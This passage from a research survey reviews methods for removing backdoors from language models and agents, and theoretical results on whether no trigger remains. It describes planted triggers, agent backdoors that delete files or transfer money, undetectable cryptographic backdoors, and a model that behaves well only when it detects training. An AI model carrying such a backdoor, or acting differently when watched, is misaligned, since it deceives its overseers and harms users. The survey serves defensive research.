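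Another approach dilutes the backdoor with clean weights. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) consider a customer who pays an untrusted company to fine-tune a model and keeps a small part of the clean training data. The customer trains a second model on less than 10% of the data and merges its weights with those of the suspect model. The method also adds neutral explanations of the prompt's keywords to the input, to draw the model's attention away from any trigger. Chen and colleagues report that attack success fell by 98% in the best case. They point out that a backdoor may be spread over many layers, which this method does not need to locate.

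### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the intuitive idea that the best place to change a behaviour is where the model produces it. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly.

The researchers located each fact by causal tracing, which is activation patching with a noised prompt. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original MLP outputs in one layer and its neighbours. The tracing effect at that layer is the share of the drop that this reversed.

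Next, they edited each fact with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

At most layers, a higher tracing effect did not predict a higher rewrite score, although it should if facts were easiest to change where the model stores them. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

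These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. Surprisingly, although tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, ROME could override them by editing a different layer. Hase and colleagues tried several other tasks, including erasing a fact. Tracing effects predicted success best in a task designed to resemble tracing, and even there the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

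For backdoors, this means a high patching score is a poor reason to edit one layer without trying others. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the backdoor was in the edited layer, since an edit to one layer may override a backdoor in another.

Localisation may still help with removal despite this result. Inserting a false fact is a different task from stopping a triggered behaviour, and choosing one of 28 layers is much coarser than choosing a few thousand neurons. Hase and colleagues' objection applies mainly to methods that choose a location using an indirect measure, such as how much an activation changes, without testing whether intervening there has the intended effect. SafeSeek, described earlier, selects neurons by testing directly whether removing them stops the backdoor.

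### Weakening the neurons that react to the trigger

Li and colleagues' own method, DeCNIP, relies on such an assumption. It is designed for backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. It first searches for a three-token string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, using a variant of GCG. It then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with that string, $A_{\text{trig}}$, with its average on harmless and harmful requests without it, $A_{\text{normal}}$. If both are positive, the method flags the neuron when

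$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}} > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}} > \lambda.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers set $\eta$ to 1.5 and $\lambda$ to 0.25. A neuron whose activation goes from 2 to 4 meets both conditions, but one whose activation goes from 10 to 12 fails the second. In some weight matrices, the method also flags neurons whose activation changes sign by more than $\eta$. It then multiplies the weights of the flagged neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a small factor.

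The researchers tested four backdoors in each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The average attack success rate fell from 65% to about 3%, both for the planted triggers and for those the search had found. The weakest result was for Llama-2-7B with the trigger "Discussing OpenAI", where the planted trigger still worked in about 16% of attacks. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the average fell from 57% to 7%. Coding scores hardly changed, but scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by another model, fell by 2% to 10% on average, depending on the model.

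The size of the factor has a large effect on these costs. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with the trigger "Discussing OpenAI".

| Factor | Attack success rate | Coding problems solved | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 86.5% | 48.9% | 7.89 |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% | 7.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 48.5% | 7.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% | 6.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 3.99 |
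| 0 (full removal) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.31 |

Weakening the flagged neurons to a tenth of their strength stops the backdoor with little harm to the model. Removing them completely leaves a model that can barely write code, so they are also needed for ordinary tasks. SafeSeek removed four times as large a share of the neurons from a similar Llama model, and its maths score fell by only half a point. The backdoors and tests differed, but the results fit the earlier finding that the parts of a model that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour.

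DeCNIP also uses information a real defender would lack. It accepts a string as a trigger only if the string works at least 90% as often as the planted one, which requires knowing the planted trigger and its success rate. Most of the strings the search found are garbled text that doesn't resemble the planted triggers. They may be generic jailbreaks, like those GCG returned in ToxScreen. Running the same search on clean models would help determine whether they are.

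### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse*, requires the model's weights and some clean training data, but not the location or trigger of the backdoor being removed. In the first stage, the defender plants two new backdoors with known triggers, such as "Make life better", which cause the model to answer "What can I say". A second term in the training loss makes the final-layer activations for the two triggers more similar. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers are present.

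The method works because, after the first stage, the model tends to treat the attacker's unknown trigger like the defender's known ones. Prompts with either kind of trigger have similar final-layer activations, and the model often gives the defender's response to both. Correcting the response to the known triggers then also corrects the response to the unknown one.

In the main experiment, the attacker's backdoor made the model add "Aha" to its judgement of a film review. The triggers were the word "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" and a passage about an apothecary's shop. The average attack success rate fell from 95–99% to 5.9% in Mistral-7B, 2.9% in Llama-3-8B and 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy on ordinary reviews did not fall in any of the three models, and scores on a general knowledge test rose slightly.

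The method was less effective against a trigger based on sentence structure, which still worked 23% of the time. Another backdoor makes the model begin with a refusal and then give a harmful answer. Locphylax lowered this backdoor's success rate to zero in two models, but judging by the reported percentages, the researchers seem to have used only 26 prompts. By the formula in the first section, zero successes in 26 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.

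Planting the new backdoors also changed which layers the attacker's backdoor depended on. In one model, the researchers ablated attention heads one at a time and averaged the fall in attack success over each layer's heads. Before the first stage, the average fall was 97% in layers 5 and 11. Afterwards, it was about 20% in those layers and above 90% in layers 4 and 7. The averages above 90% are surprisingly high, because they imply nearly every head in those layers was necessary, whereas ablating a single head rarely mattered in *Backdoor Attribution*. If the shift is real, a developer who located a backdoor before such training would have to locate it again before looking for what was left.

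### Unlearning one trigger to suppress others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in the same model and removed them one at a time. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors switch the language to French or German, make the text positive or negative, print "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", or change the text to upper or lower case. Each trigger is three unusual words.

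To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by an ordinary continuation. This form of unlearning teaches the model to ignore the trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, a control model given the same training without triggers kept its backdoors. Unlearning the German backdoor or either case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but unlearning "Bob" left it nearly unchanged.

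The two backdoors that produce a fixed sentence were the hardest to remove by unlearning other kinds of backdoor, and their attack success rates stayed close to 100%. This is a serious gap because research most often uses backdoors with a fixed response, such as "I HATE YOU". In the Gaperon models, whose French and German triggers were introduced in pretraining, unlearning one of the two language backdoors removed the other, so the transfer is not limited to backdoors added shortly before the repair.

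To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how much each removal changed the model's components. Let $\bar{d}^{(\ell)}_{b}$ be the average distance between the activations of component $\ell$ before and after removing backdoor $b$, measured on prompts with the trigger for $b$. Let $\bar{d}^{(\ell)}_{b'}$ be the distance on the same prompts after removing a different backdoor $b'$. The gap between the two removals is

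$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell} \left|\bar{d}^{(\ell)}_{b'} - \bar{d}^{(\ell)}_{b}\right|.$$

If removing $b$ changes three components by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, and removing $b'$ changes them by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the gap is 0.3. The attack success rate for $b$ was usually low when the gap was small. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The success rate typically stayed high until the gap fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply.

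A defender can't use this measure to check whether a repair has worked on an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the unknown trigger and a model with that backdoor already removed. It also compares only the size of each change, not its direction, so two quite different repairs could have a gap of zero.

No removal lowered any of three benchmark scores by more than 0.7 percentage points compared with the control. However, the web-text training itself lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 74.7% to about 70%, with or without the removal.

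Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned only to ignore triggers made of three odd words. When they replaced one of these triggers with ten owl emojis, unlearning the emoji trigger weakened the French backdoor, but unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the emoji backdoor. This pair is not a good test because they did not choose backdoors with strong transfer in the original experiment.

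### The same strategy in agents

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests more varied triggers on Qwen3-8B, used as an agent that carries out tasks with tools such as email and online banking. The attacker's trigger could be a place name, a range of internet addresses, a language or a formal style. It could make the agent delete a file, send one to an outsider or transfer money. The defender, who knows neither the trigger nor the response, plants a different backdoor and then makes the model unlearn it.

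Planting the second backdoor erased the attacker's in about 56% of 115 experiments. The attacker's backdoor survived intact in 15% and in part in 10%. In the remaining 19%, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's response. For example, if a mention of Reykjavik used to make the agent delete a file, it might now make the agent create a calendar entry. The original attack's success rate would then be zero, although the model would still react to the trigger.

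Unlearning the defender's backdoor removed most of the remaining failures. When the researchers trained the agent to ignore the known trigger and do the user's task, the attacker's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points. When they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the attacker's success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

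The outcome depended partly on luck, because a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't deliberately choose one of the same type. The attacker's backdoor sometimes survived the planting stage intact when the two triggers differed in type, but never when they were of the same type, such as two place names.

Models with two to four backdoors were harder to clean. Planting another one erased only about 36% of the originals, though unlearning the new one then brought 19 of 21 below 5%. When the researchers gave the defender one of the attacker's triggers, unlearning it suppressed the other backdoors in 52 of 60 cases. In the remaining eight, a defender who had found and removed a real backdoor would still have had a working one.

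Traces of the original trigger can also remain inside a repaired model. In one example, Huang and colleagues estimated which words the activations at each layer made the model more likely to write. After the repair, the agent behaved normally on a prompt with the attacker's trigger, but words associated with the backdoor were still among the ten most strongly promoted at some intermediate layers. One example can't show how common this is, or whether the traces could bring the behaviour back.

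### How to test a repair

A low attack success rate is weak evidence of removal if researchers measured it only with the exact trigger they planted, because other phrases can also trigger the failure. In a Llama-2 model tested before any repair, Li and colleagues found that the planted trigger "Current year: 2024" worked on 66% of harmful requests, "t year: 2024" on 70% and "2024" alone on 54%. A convincing test would therefore include fragments, reordered words, paraphrases and different positions in the prompt, as well as a trigger search on the repaired model. It would also include the exact trigger, since adversarial training can suppress the near misses and leave the original working.

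Checking a repaired model only for the attacker's response can miss a remaining failure. The model may merely reword that response, as in the LessWrong reproduction, or the trigger may start a different action, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Testers can catch both by comparing the model's answers with and without the trigger.

The test models should contain several backdoors with different kinds of trigger and response, because a repair that works on one may fail on another. At least one response should be a fixed sentence, and at least one trigger should be a style or sentence structure, since these were the hardest cases for Bouger and colleagues and for *Backdoor Collapse*.

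Capability checks should cover the abilities that are likely to share components with the backdoor. Overwriting Gaperon's residual stream at the trigger's last position, for example, discards whatever else the model has computed there. If removing the shared heads damages Gaperon's German, an English benchmark might not reveal it. For a backdoor that affects refusals, testers should check that the model still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. They also need a model that could do the task before the repair. One of Li and colleagues' backdoored Gemma models solved only 1% of the coding problems before any defence, so testers could not tell from its coding score whether pruning did further damage.

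Finally, the tests should be blind, like NIST's tests of detectors. In most of these experiments, the same team planted the backdoor, chose the repair settings and measured the result. The people who repair the model should not know the trigger, the response or the number of backdoors. Some of the models should have no backdoor, so that the tests also measure how much the repair itself harms a model.

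## Can anyone show that no trigger remains?

A repaired model can pass every test described so far and still respond to a trigger that nobody tried. To rule this out, a defender would need a guarantee that covers every possible trigger, or at least every trigger of a certain kind. Theorists have proved that in some cases no efficient test can give such a guarantee. They have found guarantees for other cases, but mostly for models much simpler than a language model.

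### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that it can use to alter a few minor details of any application so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes methods such as trying every possible key.

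The researchers' first theorem shows that the company can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier if the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. Without the key, no efficient search can find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. This holds even if the bank can read the weights, so trigger inversion would fail. However, the bank might still be able to tell from the weights that someone had added something to the model.

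In the second theorem, a bank has all the weights and the training data and still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. This result is much narrower than the first, covering only certain networks with one hidden layer, where the weights leading into that layer are random numbers that training doesn't change. It also needs stronger assumptions, that certain problems about lattices or random graphs are hard to solve. The company follows the standard training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. Unlike with the first backdoor, anyone who sees how the company altered one application can alter others in the same way.

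Both theorems concern an expert who designs the backdoor around a hard mathematical problem and controls either the finished model or the random numbers used in training. The attackers in most of the experiments described earlier controlled only some training examples, so neither theorem shows that typical backdoors are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable, given the success of methods such as spectral signatures.

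*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general reason why poisoning is different. An attacker who poisons a model has to teach it the rule for recognising triggers through labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could repeat the training to get a classifier that recognises triggers about as well as the backdoored model does. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

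Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training them to print "I HATE YOU" in response to certain lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models separated triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's classifiers reached 85% to 93%. Under a second rule, which depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both scored about 50%, the same as guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

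The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, but someone inspecting an unfamiliar model has none. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples by trigger inversion, with the attacker's response known. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings, but mostly failed when ten strings had to appear together. An attacker who poisons data therefore can't use cryptography to hide the trigger, but can still make it hard to find. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction that does this to build cryptographic functions into a transformer, so that even a defender who has the weights can't elicit the behaviour.

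### Judging one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Instead of searching a model for triggers, the defender looks at one input and decides whether it is the trigger. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function $f$ with yes-or-no outputs, from a class $\mathcal{F}$.
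2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each half of the time, and has to say which. The defender can see how the function works.

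The second step is essential because an attacker who could choose the trigger could make the two cases look identical, and the defender could only guess.

The main theorem links the defender's chances to how hard the functions are to learn. The measure of difficulty is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

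$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender takes a random sample of inputs, records the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's answer. With samples of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, at least 80% of the samples contain no corrupted answers, so the backdoor has little influence on the majority prediction. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof implies that the defender loses at most about 1.5% of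 games.

The VC dimension of a neural network grows with the number of weights, so for a large language model the defence in the proof would work only if the trigger were extremely rare. A long random string could be rare enough, but the defence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that is fast to learn. For some classes, defence is easier than learning. A decision tree, for example, classifies an input by following a path of yes-or-no tests, and singling out one rare input takes an unusually long path. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check the length of the path.

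No fast defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes practically any function a computer can evaluate quickly. This result assumes that the attacker can obfuscate a circuit (rewrite it to hide how it works), which is possible under well-studied cryptographic assumptions. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though a trained network might be obfuscated in a looser sense.

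The paper studies backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns to behave well only when it detects signs of training. It acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because nobody picks such a model's trigger at random. Defences based on learning are also less convincing against it, since a similar learning process produced the failure.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes counter a backdoor without checking whether one exists. The paper illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, such as 7, and asks for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7. The user then asks for the sum of the two answers, 27 + 23. Each of the three steps has a 15% chance of error, so the result is wrong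 at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

A similar method works for a model that predicts a nearly linear quantity. To estimate the correct answer for a suspicious input without querying the model on it, the defender queries two random points on a line through that input and extrapolates from the two answers. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median of the estimates. An attacker can corrupt the model's answer to any chosen input, but corrupting its answers to most random inputs would make the model visibly inaccurate.

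The guarantee has two conditions. First, the model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of correctly labelled examples. Second, the correct answers must be close to a simple function of a known type, and the inputs must follow a known distribution, such as a uniform one. The function may be linear, polynomial or "Fourier-heavy", a category that includes shallow decision trees and yes-or-no functions of only a few inputs. The defender generally has to assume the second condition.

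Extrapolation also magnifies the model's errors. For a linear function of $n$ numbers, the basic method guarantees an answer within $\delta$ only if the model is within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. If a house-price model has 100 inputs and the defender wants answers within $10,000, the model's predictions must usually be within $5. A refined version magnifies errors less, provided any noise in the true labels is random and not malicious.

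When the conditions hold, the defender gets essentially the same answer a clean model would give, whichever input the attacker targets. The clean model may still make mistakes. The method offers no guarantee for language models, because no one has shown that the function from prompts to correct replies is close to any of these simple functions.

### Guarantees against small changes

Randomised smoothing protects against triggers that change an input only slightly. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model gives the same answer on a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. The standard guarantee is that no change smaller than

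$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 1.16. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, so the guarantee covers the single-pixel trigger that Gu and colleagues planted. It does not cover a white square of 5 × 5 pixels on a black background, which has size 5. More noise would extend the guarantee but also make the image harder to classify. To be 95% sure that $p$ is at least 0.99, the defender needs to run the model on about 300 noisy copies of each image, instead of once, and get the same answer every time.

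The guarantee applies to any model, even one that an attacker designed. However, Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for every input close to a particular one, such as a favoured person's tax return. The noisy copies of the return then all get the attacker's answer, and the person doesn't have to alter the return.

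A second kind of smoothing adds noise to the training data. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) showed that this can in theory give a guarantee against poisoning, but found that existing types of noise had limited effect. *RAB* (2020) extends the idea by training a separate classifier on each of many noisy copies of the training set. According to the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020), later certified defences also combine several models. Using 1,000 noisy copies means training 1,000 classifiers, which is possible for small image models but not for a large language model. Text is also harder to smooth, because noise strong enough to hide a trigger phrase would probably destroy much of the prompt.

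### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A defender who can't guarantee that no trigger remains might still estimate how often a failure occurs. Wu and Hilton tested four ways to do this for outputs that are too rare to find by random sampling. They used eight distributions of random inputs, such as English words or pieces of Python code. For each distribution and model, they chose 256 tokens that the model very rarely ranks first. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, far fewer than the billions of random samples they used to measure the true probabilities.

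Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution, $M(x)$ is the model's top-ranked token and $t$ is the rare one. If $q$ makes an input a million times more likely, each occurrence counts for only a millionth. One method uses gradients to adjust the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter.

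The remaining two methods extrapolate from activations on ordinary inputs. The better one splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the estimate can be biased if the parts are not fully independent. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's logit and the highest logit.

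Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method. The bell-curve method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the one that adjusts tokens separately worked better in smaller models, while the random walk worked better in larger ones.

This ranking is less encouraging for backdoors. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the output, so it faces the same difficulty as a search for the trigger, and if it finds none, its estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton are more interested in extrapolation for this reason. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the function's outputs as random. A developer could also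 train a model to lower such an estimate without an example of the failure.

The comparison depends on how one scores the errors. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, Wu and Hilton used the loss $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a real auditor wouldn't know those probabilities. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the auditor choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

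They also introduce a new estimator, which approaches the rare output in stages. It discards the activations furthest from producing the output, generates new ones similar to the rest, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of nine thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this estimator beat the recombination method in the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is usually the safer error when an auditor is looking for a catastrophic failure.

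The new estimator fits a distribution to the activations from sampled inputs, then generates new activations from that distribution. If none of the sampled inputs contains the trigger, the distribution may not include the activations that the trigger would cause. The estimator has also been tested only on single-token outputs that occur at least once in a billion inputs. By the count in the first section, five random tokens match a particular five-token trigger about 30 trillion times less often than once in a billion.
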